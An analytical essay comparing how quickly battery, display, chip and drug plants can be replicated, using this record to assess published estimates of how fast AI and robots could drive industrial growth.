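Total capacity rose from 120,000 sheets a month at the end of 2017 to 420,000 at the end of 2019, counting each fab at its full design capacity from the day it opened. That is a doubling time of 1.1 years, but the calculation starts from a single fab and ignores the time fabs take to reach full output. Growth then almost stopped. After the fifth fab, the main addition was BOE's planned expansion of B17 by 25,000 sheets a month, which would raise the total by 5 percent.

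Growth was much slower for the display industry as a whole. Even if companies had built every Gen 10.5 fab under discussion in 2017 within three years and closed no older ones, the world's capacity for large panels would have grown by at most 60 percent, on Information Display's estimate. The doubling time would then have been

3 × ln 2 / ln 1.6 ≈ 4.4 years

Falling panel prices explain the end of the boom better than any limit on how fast companies could copy fabs. BOE and TCL CSOT knew how to build more of these fabs but had little reason to.

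### How shortages turn into overcapacity

Battery makers went through a similar cycle. In 2021 CATL was using 95 percent of its capacity and customers wanted more. Manufacturers could order new plants in response, but these took one to three years to open, and many opened at about the same time. McKerracher estimated that demand for vehicle and storage batteries was about 950 GWh in 2023, little more than a third of the world's capacity.

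The surplus was still large in 2025, when electric vehicles and grid storage used about 1,740 GWh of batteries and the world could nominally make more than 4,000 GWh. CATL's factories were running at nearly full capacity, so the idle capacity must have belonged mostly to other companies. Some of it was in plants that were still ramping up, or that made cells that were too expensive or of a type few customers wanted. Good, cheap cells can therefore be scarce during a general surplus, and the best manufacturers may keep building factories.

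Battery material makers also overbuilt. The IEA reports that many leading producers of cathode material have operated at a significant loss since 2023, and that many producers are still expanding. These losses help keep battery prices low but make it harder to finance new material plants, especially outside China. The price of lithium more than doubled in the year to early 2026, partly because demand for storage batteries grew faster than expected.

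Another surplus is possible. In mid-2026 CATL had 764 GWh under construction, equal to almost three-quarters of its working capacity, and its competitors are expanding too. In October, Gasgoo reported that CATL was already responding to investors' concerns about demand in 2027. The IEA expects electric vehicles to use almost 3,000 GWh of batteries in 2030 under current and stated policies, up from about 1,200 in 2025. At that rate, demand from electric vehicles would take nearly four years to double, so companies that build as if recent growth will continue will need to sell the extra batteries for storage or other new uses.

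### How fast a large industry can double

At a scale of hundreds of gigawatt-hours a year or more, the battery data support a sustained doubling time of about one and a half to three years. World deployment doubled about every 1.9 years from 2020 to 2025, near the fast end of this range. CATL's capacity grew at the slow end from 2022 to 2025, but near the fast end in the latest year. From 2020 to 2023 it doubled every year, the fastest sustained growth in these figures, but from a much smaller base. Large display fabs as a group grew about as fast for two years, starting from almost nothing.

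The slowest growth in the range reflects weak demand. CATL and BOE both cut back on expansion when they had idle lines or falling prices, though they still knew how to copy plants. A three-year doubling time is therefore a poor estimate of how fast they could have grown if customers had wanted everything they could make.

Finance has limited some companies much more than others. According to the IEA, LG Energy Solution's annual capital spending rose from around $3 billion in 2021 to about $9 billion in 2024, when it would have made an operating loss without American tax credits. Spending then fell to about $7.5 billion in 2025. By contrast, CATL announced in July 2026, when its production lines were almost full, that it would spend 20 to 40 billion yuan buying back its own shares, according to EnergyTrend. This suggests that CATL either could not turn the money into working plants straight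 away or doubted that demand would last.

Copying speed probably matters most when growth is fastest, in years such as 2021 and 2026, when companies could sell nearly everything they made. The same growth rate also gets harder to sustain as the industry gets larger. Wuxi Lead puts the capacity of a large production line at up to 6 GWh, so CATL added the equivalent of at least 60 lines in the year to mid-2026. Doubling CATL's capacity again at the same rate would take at least 175 more lines in about 20 months, and the companies that make and start up the machines would have to expand almost as quickly.

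## Why leading-edge chip fabs are harder to copy

Battery makers can order production lines from several competing suppliers, but a company copying a leading-edge chip fab, which makes the most advanced chips, has to buy its most important machines from a single firm. It also has to run a far longer process and wait months for a finished wafer.

A chip fab builds circuits much as an LCD fab makes transistors on glass, by patterning one thin film after another. An LCD panel needs four or five rounds of patterning, whereas Intel's *Press Kit* gives 70 masks for a chip of its 14-nanometre generation, which is several generations old. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling fab cycle times* puts an advanced process at 600 to 1,000 steps or more. The US chip industry's association counted up to 1,400 steps in 2021, according to EmbeddedRelated.

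*Implications of Technology Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* (Wong and Plummer, 2023) describes names such as "3-nanometre" as umbrella terms for successive generations of process. The names no longer measure any part of the chip, but some operations do need nanometre accuracy. In those operations, a change of a thousandth of a degree can matter a great deal, according to *Financial performance* in the 2025 annual report of ASML, the Dutch equipment maker.

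The table compares a leading-edge chip fab with three other kinds of plant. The chip figures also draw on Intel's *What does it take to build a fab?* and van Gerven's *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (2025). Entries marked "est." are rough estimates or calculations, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| | Leading-edge chip fab | Battery cell plant | Large LCD fab | Biologics plant |
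|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process steps | Up to 1,400 (EmbeddedRelated) | 15 broad stages (Porsche), or up to 140 steps (est.) | 4 or 5 rounds of patterning for the transistors (est.) | 10 to 15 main operations (est.) |
| Smallest controlled dimension | Nanometres (ASML) | Microns, in the coating (CATL) | A few microns, in the lines (est.) | None comparable |
| Equipment | 1,200 tools (Intel) | About 6 complete lines for 34 GWh a year (Lead Intelligent) | – | 12 large tanks (Samsung Biologics) |
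| Time for one unit to pass through | 120 days (van Gerven) | About 10 days for the slow final steps (est.) | 4 to 8 days for the transistors, at a chip fab's pace per layer (est.) | 11 to 18 days of reactor time per batch (Joe and colleagues, Cytiva) |
| Cost | Over $10 billion (Intel) | €2.7 billion planned for 34 GWh (CATL) | 46 billion yuan, about $7 billion (BOE) | $1.5 billion (Samsung Biologics) |
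| Build time | 3 to 4 years (Intel) | 12 to 18 months in China (Caixin Global), 37 to 39 in Hungary (Evertiq) | 22 to 25 months (BOE) | 24 months, including validation (Samsung Biologics) |
| Ramp | 1 to 2 years (TSMC's chairman, in SemiWiki) | Passes 90 percent yield in the fifth year, on average (Fraunhofer) | 6 months from first panel to target yield (BOE) | 1 to 2.5 years to transfer and approve a drug (est.) |

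The chip fab has by far the most steps and tools and costs the most, but its ramp is not the longest. The ramp figures measure different things, and Fraunhofer's average includes newcomers, but even so, the number of steps predicts ramp time poorly.

### Losses over a thousand steps

More steps give a process more chances to fail. If 99.9 percent of units survive each step, the overall yield is

20 steps: 0.999²⁰ ≈ 98 percent

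1,000 steps: 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent

If a copied plant loses twice as much at each step, so that 99.8 percent survive, the 20-step process still yields 96 percent, but the 1,000-step process yields only 14 percent. To yield 90 percent over 1,000 steps, a fab could lose only about one unit in 9,500 at each step. A small difference between plants can therefore ruin a long process while hardly affecting a short one, which helps explain why Intel wanted its fabs to match down to the pipes.

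Real fabs don't lose chips in quite this way. A speck of dust usually kills one chip and leaves the others on the wafer unharmed, so chipmakers count fatal defects per unit of area. If a chip has area A and fatal defects occur at random with density D, then

yield = e^(−A × D)

If a fab leaves 0.1 fatal defects per square centimetre (an assumed figure), 90 percent of one-square-centimetre chips work, but only 45 percent of large AI processors measuring eight square centimetres do. A copied fab can therefore produce enough working chips for a phone-chip customer but too few for an AI-chip customer. Japan's industry ministry uses defect density to assess Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, which it expects to meet a yearly target on its pilot line (METI, 2026).

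Fabs can also repair or work around some faults. If the resist pattern is misaligned, they can strip the resist and redo the pattern before etching. Memory chips have spare rows of cells to replace bad ones, and a processor with a faulty core can be sold as a cheaper product with that core switched off.

A defect density of 0.1 per square centimetre is 1,000 per square metre, about 25,000 times the most that BOE's Wuhan LCD fab could have had at its reported yield. Chip fabs can tolerate this because chips are so small that many have no defects. But chips have far finer features than LCDs, so a particle that would do no harm on a television panel can break a chip's wiring.

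### About three rounds of learning a year

Wafers spend most of their time in a fab waiting. Semiconductor Engineering put the average time in the fab at 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer in 2017, though EmbeddedRelated describes up to two days as more realistic. Wafers usually travel in lots of 25, and none can move on until the whole lot has finished. A lot can spend 45 minutes at a lithography machine that needs only a minute per wafer.

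Lots also queue for machines. In the simplest model of a queue, if a machine is busy for a share u of the time,

average time at the machine = processing time / (1 − u)

In a simple queueing model, a batch of wafers takes twice its processing time to finish at 50 percent utilisation and ten times its processing time at 90 percent. Fabs schedule their work better than in this model, but a chipmaker can still get results sooner by leaving very expensive machines idle more of the time.

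If engineers have to see a finished product before they make the next change, the number of rounds in a year is 365 divided by the cycle time:

battery line, 10 days: about 36 rounds

chip fab, 120 days: about 3 rounds

A long cycle also puts more product at risk. A fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month and takes four months to finish them has 200,000 in progress. Futurum's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* prices an advanced wafer at $20,000 to $30,000, so a fault that goes undetected until the final test could put at least $4 billion of sales at risk.

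Engineers shorten this wait where they can by inspecting wafers partway through, running lots with different settings side by side, and building test transistors that need only the early layers. Rapidus had good transistor results in July 2025, 12 days after its first lot entered the line, according to Converge Digest. These shortcuts work less well for faults that depend on many layers together.

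Futurum estimates that chipmakers used to take three to six months to bring a new design to a commercial yield, and now take about a year for advanced chips. Semiconductor Engineering puts one production round at roughly 40 days for the older 28-nanometre generation, so three to six months allowed two to four full rounds. If a round now takes 120 days, a year allows three. Engineers may therefore need about as many rounds as before, and much of the extra time could come from each round taking longer. A copied fab that makes an existing design should need fewer rounds.

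Rapidus is relying on a shorter production cycle. Van Gerven reports that it processes wafers one at a time and aims for a cycle of 50 days, or 15 for urgent lots. Three rounds of 50 days would take five months. Rapidus has not yet shown that this works in volume production.

### ASML's output

The finest layers of an advanced chip need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints patterns with light of a very short wavelength. Only ASML makes the machines, and it recorded sales of 48 in 2025 and 44 in 2024.

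Before TSMC's 3-nanometre process went into volume production, SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm wafer shipments pushed into* estimated that each wafer would need 30 to 35 EUV exposures. Ten machines could then support about 15,000 wafers a month. ASML's newer model prints 220 wafers an hour instead of 160, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. A fab making 50,000 of these wafers a month would therefore need roughly

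older machines: 10 × 50,000 / 15,000 ≈ 33

newer machines: 33 × 160 / 220 ≈ 24

ASML (2026) put its capacity at around 65 standard EUV machines for the year. All of them would equip two or three fabs of this size, but memory makers want them too.

ASML plans to raise capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and is considering another 30 percent in 2028, which would bring it to about 110 machines a year. In October it said that even this would not fully meet demand, according to *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026). At 30 percent a year, capacity doubles every 2.6 years, which is within the range for batteries. But a battery maker, unlike a leading-edge chip maker, can turn to another supplier when one is fully booked, since even Wuxi Lead has only about 15 percent of the market for battery equipment.

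More money would not get a chipmaker around this limit quickly. According to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm Fab Costs*, TSMC at one time planned to spend $40 billion in Arizona on capacity for 50,000 wafers a month, including 30,000 on the 3-nanometre process. The 3-nanometre capacity would have needed about 20 of the older EUV machines. At $150 million each, the machines would have cost $3 billion, a small part of the budget, but the rest of the 3-nanometre line would have been useless without them.

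Upgrading EUV machines already in use offers some relief by increasing the output of existing fabs, though a new fab still needs its own machines. ASML upgraded many EUV machines in customers' fabs in 2025, and demand for upgrades exceeded its expectations again in the third quarter of 2026.

### Water, air and vibration

A typical Intel fab has four levels, and three of them support the one where chips are made. Those three hold air-handling systems, pumps, transformers and pipes. A fab has about 1,500 pieces of utility equipment besides its 1,200 tools. For Fab 42 in Arizona, Intel planned a water plant to treat 9.1 million gallons (34 million litres) of wastewater a day.

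A leading-edge fab's yield depends partly on its site. A trace of metal in the rinse water or a small shift in room temperature can lower yield, and engineers may look for the fault in the wrong machine. A company can buy the same tools for every fab, but the ground and local water differ between sites, so it also has to build equipment that keeps those differences from affecting the process.

An earthquake in Japan gave an idea of how sensitive the tools are. It struck Kumamoto, where TSMC has one working fab and is building another, on 28 July 2026. Liu (2026) put its magnitude at 7.1 in *TSMC Kumamoto fab faces first major quake test with chip-material supplies secured*. By the next day, utilities were working normally and builders had returned to the second site, but TSMC was still inspecting and recalibrating equipment in the working fab (Joseph Chen, DIGITIMES, 2026). That fab was fully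 back to normal by 4 August (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's Kumamoto fab back to normal after earthquake*, 2026).

### Processes that age quickly

*Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (Shilov, 2026) reports that by June 2026 TSMC was ramping up its N2 process at several fabs at once, less than four years after the previous generation, its 3-nanometre process, entered volume production. TSMC plans to start volume production of the next generation, A14, in 2028. If a fab takes three to five years to build and ramp up, a copy ordered when a process enters volume production will reach full output after at least one newer process has arrived.

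BOE had more time to copy its factory than leading-edge chipmakers do, because the glass size it introduced in 2017 is still standard for large televisions. A chipmaker that waits for its first fab to work well before copying it may miss the years when the process earns the most. TSMC avoids that wait by increasing N2 production at several fabs at once, but each fab then has less experience from the others to learn from.

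Strong demand for AI chips has weakened this constraint for now. TSMC's second Arizona fab will start making 3-nanometre chips almost five years after the company's fabs in Taiwan did, but customers still want them.

### Kumamoto and Arizona

Comparing TSMC's overseas fabs helps separate difficulties caused by the manufacturing process from those caused by the location. TSMC began building its first Kumamoto fab in April 2022 and opened it on 24 February 2024, according to DIGITIMES's *Japan Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing, Inc. (JASM)* (2026). Volume production began that December, 32 months after construction started. In Arizona, construction began in April 2021. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) dates the start of high-volume production there to late 2024, which is 42 to 44 months after construction began.

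Arizona's process is much more advanced, making 4-nanometre chips, while the first Kumamoto fab makes older chips from roughly the 12- to 28-nanometre generations. That could explain why Arizona took 10 to 12 months longer. Location alone could also explain the whole gap, because in VerWey's data, American fabs of the 2010s took about 11 months longer on average to reach production than Japanese fabs had since 1990. Comparing two fabs can't prove that location is the cause, though, and VerWey's averages cover different periods.

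In July 2023 TSMC postponed the opening of its Arizona fab, blaming a shortage of local workers who could install its specialised equipment. It sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. CATL did much the same in Thuringia.

Once the Arizona machines were running, the copy seems to have worked very well. TSMC doesn't publish yields for individual fabs, but Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that the head of TSMC's American business had said Arizona's yield was about four percentage points higher than that of comparable fabs in Taiwan. In January 2025 C.C. Wei told investors that Arizona's yield was comparable to Taiwan's and that Kumamoto's was very good, but he gave no figures for either.

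These are the company's own claims, but its sales support them. GeekRadar reports that Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the Arizona fab in 2026. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the fab is also contributing to TSMC's profits. LG's battery plant in Poland had a far simpler process to copy, but its yield was still between 70% and 80% when it was one to two years old.

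TSMC's second Arizona fab shows what now takes time in building a fab. Builders completed the structure in 2025, but the machines were not due to start moving in until the fourth quarter of 2026, at least nine months later. Some of that time will have gone on clean rooms and utilities, and some may have been spent waiting for tools. TSMC plans to reach volume production in the second half of 2027, only 6 to 15 months after the machines start moving in, which suggests that it expects few surprises from a process it knows well. *TSMC expands Japan footprint with 3nm fab, advanced packaging push* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company is also preparing to make 3-nanometre chips in Kumamoto. Running the same process in Taiwan, the United States and Japan should make the effect of location easier to measure.

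Rapidus will test how much of TSMC's success came from experience. It broke ground in northern Japan in September 2023 and put its first wafers into the line in June 2025, 21 months later and only about two months slower than the Japanese average. A newcomer can evidently build a fab quickly. Rapidus sent more than 150 engineers to Albany, New York, to learn its 2-nanometre process with IBM, and about 80 later returned to set it up in Japan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*. It has not published yield figures. It plans mass production in 2027, 18 to 30 months after its first wafers, but Northvolt's experience is a reason to be cautious about that date.

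### Where other industries are as hard or harder

Flexible OLED screens are probably as hard to copy as chips in one important respect, because an OLED fab can't redo a misplaced organic layer the way a chip fab can strip and reapply misaligned resist. BOE still trails Samsung on the most demanding panels nine years after opening its first flexible OLED plant.

Battery plants have fewer steps than chip fabs, but their materials are harder to keep constant. Slurry can change from one batch to the next, and thin foil stretches and wrinkles as it moves. Many recent battery plants also belong to companies with little experience. TSMC, by contrast, has mostly copied its own fabs, so its results are weak evidence of how an inexperienced chipmaker would do.

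Copying a drug plant involves a delay that good engineering can't remove. The drug maker usually has to store samples for months and then wait for a regulator, even if the new site's first batch is as good as anything the old site made. A chip customer also has to qualify a new fab, as AMD did in Phoenix with its server processors, but it can accept the chips as soon as they pass its tests.

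## What the record suggests about AI-driven industrial growth

Some forecasters use the term "industrial explosion" for the growth that would follow if automated factories built more automated factories. Researchers have used three quite different methods to estimate how fast it could start.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, compares what American factories produce in a year with the value of their buildings and machines. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses official tables of what 402 American industries buy from one another. Both assume that AI can do the work people now do, with robots handling the physical part. Denain and Rivière ask how fast robot production could grow after a sudden jump in demand, assuming people still run the factories.

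| Estimate | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Output and capital of US manufacturing | The number of robots first doubles in about a year |
| Binder | Purchases and capital of 402 US industries | Output doubles in about a year, or well under two with construction delays |
| Denain and Rivière | Past demand shocks and factory build times | Output of established kinds of robot doubles in 10 to 16 months, but new factories take 6 to 9 months at best in China and two years or more in the West |

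### How much a factory can make in a year

If a $1 billion factory could make $1 billion of new factories and machines a year, it would double the stock of capital in a year. For US manufacturing in 2022, Forethought gives $2.6 billion of value added (sales minus purchased materials and services) and $5.4 billion of capital. Both figures must be in trillions, since a single leading-edge chip fab costs more than $10 billion. The slip doesn't affect the ratio:

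5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

The doubling time could be somewhat shorter than two years, because new factories can start building others before the two years are up. With continuous reinvestment, it would be ln 2 × 2.1, or about 1.4 years. But some of the value added has to pay for replacing worn-out machines. If 8 percent of the capital wears out each year (an assumed figure), the doubling time rises to 1.7 years, so two years is a reasonable round number.

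Forethought shortens the first doubling from two years to one by assuming that AI would manage factories much better than people do, which might cut the time by a factor of two to four. This is the least certain step. The note estimates that the best firms are about three times as productive as the average. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts detailing his method, Binder uses narrower comparisons within industries. A plant at the 90th percentile gets roughly 50 percent more output from the same inputs than an average one, and only about a third of the spread between plants reflects things AI could plausibly improve. On those figures, Forethought's first doubling would take closer to two years than one. The note is tentative, and at one point gives "a few years" for the first doublings.

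Forethought also calculates that a robot working day and night, and doing twice as much per hour as an average worker, might replace $240,000 of labour a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar calculation and adds that outside investment could make the number of robots grow faster than their earnings alone would allow. The limit would then be how fast companies could build robots.

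Even if robots pay for themselves quickly, the economy can take much longer to double. A robot's price covers the use of an existing factory, but making far more robots would require new factories. Binder assumes a cheaper robot, at $30,000, and gets a payback time of six weeks, but still finds that the economy takes about a year to double, because most of the capital the economy needs is buildings, machinery and power stations, not robots.

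Binder's tables include those other things. In simplified notation, the outputs of all the industries, x, have to satisfy

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where A is the materials and services that industries use up, D is the replacement of worn-out capital, B is the capital each industry needs per unit of annual output, and g is the growth rate. The highest g that balances the equation is the fastest the economy could grow if it reinvested everything. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder adds the obstacles one at a time. The doubling times below come from the growth rates in that post.

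| Included in the calculation | Plants run as they do now | Plants run round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Also the cost of robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Also more expensive mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Also delays of 6 months for buildings and 1 month for equipment | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Also goods and services for people | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

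Consumption slows growth more than any of the other obstacles. Davidson conceded a similar point in the comments on *The Industrial Explosion*. The note's method assumes that the economy reinvests all its output. Economies now reinvest about 20 percent, and at that rate each doubling would take five times as long. Binder expects competition between companies and countries to push reinvestment far above today's level. An economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months.

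Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that earlier models by Davidson and others depend on a "knife edge" condition that extra capital is always as productive as the capital before it. The two calculations above make much the same assumption, but a small departure from it would slow growth only slightly at first. If output rose with capital to the power of 0.9, each doubling of capital would lower the growth rate by about 7 percent, and ten doublings would halve it. The objection therefore applies more strongly to predictions of a thousandfold expansion than to predictions of a fast first doubling.

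### What a delay does to growth

A factory that opens today had to be paid for earlier, when the economy was smaller. *The AI Industrial Explosion* includes a one-industry model of this effect. If capital yields new capital at a rate r, but only after a delay L, then growth g satisfies

g = r · e^(−gL)

With r = 0.69 a year, which gives a doubling time of one year if there is no delay, the results are:

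| Delay | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 year |
| 6 months | 1.3 years |
| 1 year | 1.6 years |
| 2 years | 2.0 years |
| 3 years | 2.4 years |

These figures are illustrative because r is an assumption and differs between industries. L is the average wait between spending money and getting useful output, so it depends on both the build time and the ramp, but it is usually shorter than the two combined. Companies spend money gradually during construction, so the average dollar waits about half the build time. If output then climbs steadily, the average unit of capacity comes online about halfway through the ramp.

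Tesla's Shanghai car factory took about nine months to reach trial cars and about another year to reach volume production. That makes L about 10 or 11 months and the doubling time 1.5 years. For a TSMC fab, using the midpoints of the ranges TSMC's chairman gave for building and ramping up, L is about two years and the doubling time is 2.0 years. The fab takes more than twice as long as the car factory, but the doubling time is only a third longer because a growing economy can have many fabs under way at once.

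Delays also reduce the benefit of better management. Doubling r cuts the doubling time from 1.0 year to 0.5 when there is no delay, but only from 2.4 years to 1.7 when there is a three-year delay. Halving that delay instead would shorten the doubling time by about as much.

Binder's estimate holds up fairly well with longer construction times. Even with average delays of two years for buildings and six months for equipment, the round-the-clock economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion* doubles in 1.5 years. But six months is short for battery equipment, since Wuxi Lead takes about a year and a half to make a machine and get it accepted. Binder later added a startup delay for 19 industries, including chipmaking, and found a similar growth rate. That version assumes that AI eliminates all regulatory delay and cuts construction times to the shortest ever achieved.

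Mines take even longer to open. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out that exploration and feasibility work take over a decade, and planning and construction then take more than four years. Davidson replied that a three-year construction time doesn't prevent the economy from doubling every year, because companies could open eight times as many mines every three years. The arithmetic is right, and battery makers expand in the same way, but someone has to order the mines years before anyone needs the metal.

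The delay may also grow with the size of the project. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes this pattern in AI companies. They could once rent small amounts of computing power almost immediately, but to keep growing they now need new data centres and more chip production, which take years.

### Wartime production and robots

Denain and Rivière look at how human-run industries responded when demand suddenly rose, which lets them avoid the question of how productive automated factories would be. They list annual output growth before and after each shock, and the table converts these figures into doubling times.

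| Product | Doubling time before the shock | Doubling time afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 3.1 years | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 9 months | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 2.5 years | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | Almost no growth | 5 months |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 6.6 years | 2.5 years |
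| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | Almost no growth | 16 months |

Several of these industries grew faster than CATL did at its fastest. However, the figures measure output, and much of the wartime increase came from car factories that switched to military vehicles. Those factories already had buildings, machine tools and workers, so the growth was partly like CATL's when it restarted idle lines. The American rubber industry had to be built from almost nothing, which took four years even with government money. Governments could also order whole industries to change what they made.

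Robot production shows how much the starting point matters. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with output doubling every six months. Output of robotic arms was about 570,000 and doubling every eight years. Most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, so the growth in humanoid output is a poor guide to mass production.

They then estimated how many factories, workers and parts robots would need, to see what might limit production. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 workers to build them and about as many or more to run them. Reducers, the precision gearboxes in a robot's joints, are scarcer. The world's entire supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

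If demand for useful robots soared at the end of 2027, extrapolating from the past shocks would give 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. After allowing for factories and reducers, Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. These lower figures are a good reason to check what a new product is made of before applying a past growth rate to it.

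The best build time estimated for China, 6 to 9 months, relies heavily on Tesla's Shanghai factory, chosen because assembling cars is similar to assembling humanoid robots. The comparison seems fair for final assembly, but the plants that make the robots' battery cells and chips are likely to take longer. In the West, converting a car plant can be much quicker than building one from scratch. Ford switched its Louisville plant to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months.

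Denain and Rivière say it is unclear whether the past shocks are too optimistic or too pessimistic a guide to AI-driven industrial growth. Demand for robots that could replace human workers might be far larger than demand for tanks. Denain and Rivière also leave out most of the effect of robots helping to build more robots, which they expect to matter after the first few waves of production.

### Are batteries, displays and drugs a good guide?

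Battery production capacity has recently doubled every one and a half to three years, which is close to or slower than the estimates for AI-driven growth. Part of the difference is due to weak demand, which at times slowed CATL, BOE and BioNTech. Weak demand would be less of a problem in an economy that used most of its output to expand, because its factories would buy one another's products.

A shortage of experienced workers also slowed these industries. If AI could do the job of those CATL flew to Thuringia, companies could start production lines in many places at once. The record may well understate, then, how fast a single industry could grow after a large advance in AI.

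On the other hand, each industry could draw on a much larger economy. CATL bought its machines, copper and electricity from companies that didn't have to double in size whenever CATL did. If every industry grew at once, the machine makers, mines and power stations would have to grow as well. Forethought mentions solar panels, smartphones and electric cars as goods whose numbers have doubled about every two years, but those industries could also draw on a much larger economy.

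*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that machinery, now 1.1 percent of US output, would make up 17.1 percent in the fastest-growing economy, while construction would rise from 4.7 to 19.5 percent. In Binder's simulation of the transition, in a later part of the paper, machinery output doubled within months, while electricity and other utilities were the slowest of the key sectors. With half of output reinvested and an average delay of six months, they took 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. Reusing existing buildings and machines saved a few months at most, because people still need most of them and houses are little use for building factories.

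A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* argued that today's solar panels take one to four years to generate the energy used to make them, so an economy that relied on them could hardly double in less than a year. Others replied that better technology could shorten the payback time, and Davidson noted that duckweed, a small water plant that lives on sunlight, doubles in days. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses projected 2030 costs and gives doubling times of about 1.5 years for an economy run on solar power and batteries and 1.4 years for one run on nuclear power. The solar figure assumes four hours of battery storage, which Binder has since agreed is not enough.

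Chips are a harder problem. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that leading-edge chip production might be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that companies could make up for long lead times by expanding chip production, though he had not studied the question in detail. The small share of capital doesn't rule out a bottleneck, because EUV lithography machines are also a small part of a fab's cost and still limit how many advanced fabs companies can equip. Another commenter suggested that production of older chips, which don't need EUV, would be much easier to expand. That would help with motors and sensors, but less with the processors that run advanced AI.

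The record therefore probably underestimates how fast a single industry with unlimited customers could grow, and makes it seem that a whole economy could grow at the same rate sooner than it really could.

### Which delays AI could shorten

The plants in these industries lost time for many reasons, and AI would not help equally with all of them.

| Delay | Example | What AI or robots could do | What would remain |
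|---|---|---|---|
| Design and planning | 1 to 3 months comparing two drug sites | Most of the analysis | Checks of the real equipment |
| Installation | About a year from delivery to acceptance at Wuxi Lead's customers | Work round the clock and coordinate suppliers | Transport and test runs |
| Training | Experienced Chinese workers in Thuringia | Guide new staff or do the work | Learning what experts have not written down |
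| Fault-finding | Yields in the 70s at LG's Polish plant | Find likely causes in production data | Trials on the real line |
| Finishing battery cells | About 10 days | Replace some tests with predictions | Soaking and ageing |
| Processing a wafer | About 120 days | Reduce queues between machines | Hundreds of steps in sequence |
| Drug stability tests | 3 to 6 months | Choose better tests | Most of the storage time |
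| Permits | 3 to 5 months at Tesla's Berlin factory | Prepare documents faster | Official decisions and public consultation |

AI could probably help soonest with training, because that doesn't require capable robots. Forethought imagines workers wearing cameras and microphones while an AI system watches and gives each of them specific advice. A new operator in Poland could then get much of the help that a colleague in South Korea gets from the person at the next machine. Forethought estimates that AI direction, together with better-run firms and office workers moving into manual jobs, could raise physical output about tenfold before robots took over. Part of that gain depends on the same high estimate of how much better the best firms are.

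The AI system would also have to learn the job. Another commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* described a machine that works only if someone tightens a particular screw first. Even Intel's well-documented fab had gaps of this kind in its records, such as the missing evidence about its furnace racks. But once an AI system had learned something at one plant, a company could copy the system to every other plant at once, which it can't do with experienced people.

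Fault-finding combines a part AI could shorten with a part it couldn't:

time spent learning = number of trials × time per trial

Suppose a battery line needs 18 trials of 10 days each to reach a good yield. If AI chose experiments well enough to need only six trials, learning would take two months instead of six. A chip fab that needs three rounds of 120 days each would take about a year, and even if AI needed only one round, it would take four months. Running trials in parallel would shorten both but would require more machines and material.

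An engineer who builds AI models for a Samsung chip fab in the United States is much more sceptical than Binder. In *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, the engineer expects AI to speed up yield analysis, design, planning and training. AI would not speed up the wafers' passage through the fab, the weeks or months of testing that new equipment needs, or the curing of concrete, which often takes about a month to reach full strength. The engineer guesses that even with humanoid robots, leading-edge capacity would grow by 17 to 18 percent a year over the next two to three years, instead of 14 percent.

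The engineer admits that this is a guess from personal experience, and it may be too low. ASML plans to increase its capacity for EUV machines by 30 percent in 2027. But slow growth is more plausible over such a short period, since fabs take two to four years to build by the engineer's figures. Even very capable AI could do little in that time except improve existing fabs and finish those under construction. Binder's annual doubling applies to a later period, after the economy has adapted.

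Binder accepts some of the same physical limits. His faster estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a doubling time of four to eight months, allows for factories with less office space, cheaper machines that wear out sooner and more labour-intensive methods. It still includes time for concrete to harden, furnace linings to cure, chip yields to rise and cells to grow. Companies can avoid some physical limits by using a different process, such as making mRNA vaccines without living cells or coating battery electrodes dry, but they then have to ramp up the new process.

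Legal delays depend more on governments than on technology, as the quick approval of Marburg and the immigration raid in Georgia show. AI could prepare better applications, but it could issue permits or visas only if a government let it.

Binder argues that strict countries could delay an industrial explosion but not stop it, because factories would move to places that allowed them and the strict countries would fall behind. Tesla's quick start in Shanghai gives this some support. But Tesla went on to build in Germany, and CATL in Hungary, despite much longer build times. Companies also care about being near their customers, and governments can influence where they build through tariffs, subsidies and export controls.

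Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, describes roughly annual doubling as possible even under heavy regulation. Vasco Grilo, sharing Moorhouse's post of the interview (2026), wrote that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This criticism is fair because the tables show how much an economy could reinvest, and people would still have to decide how much of that growth they wanted.
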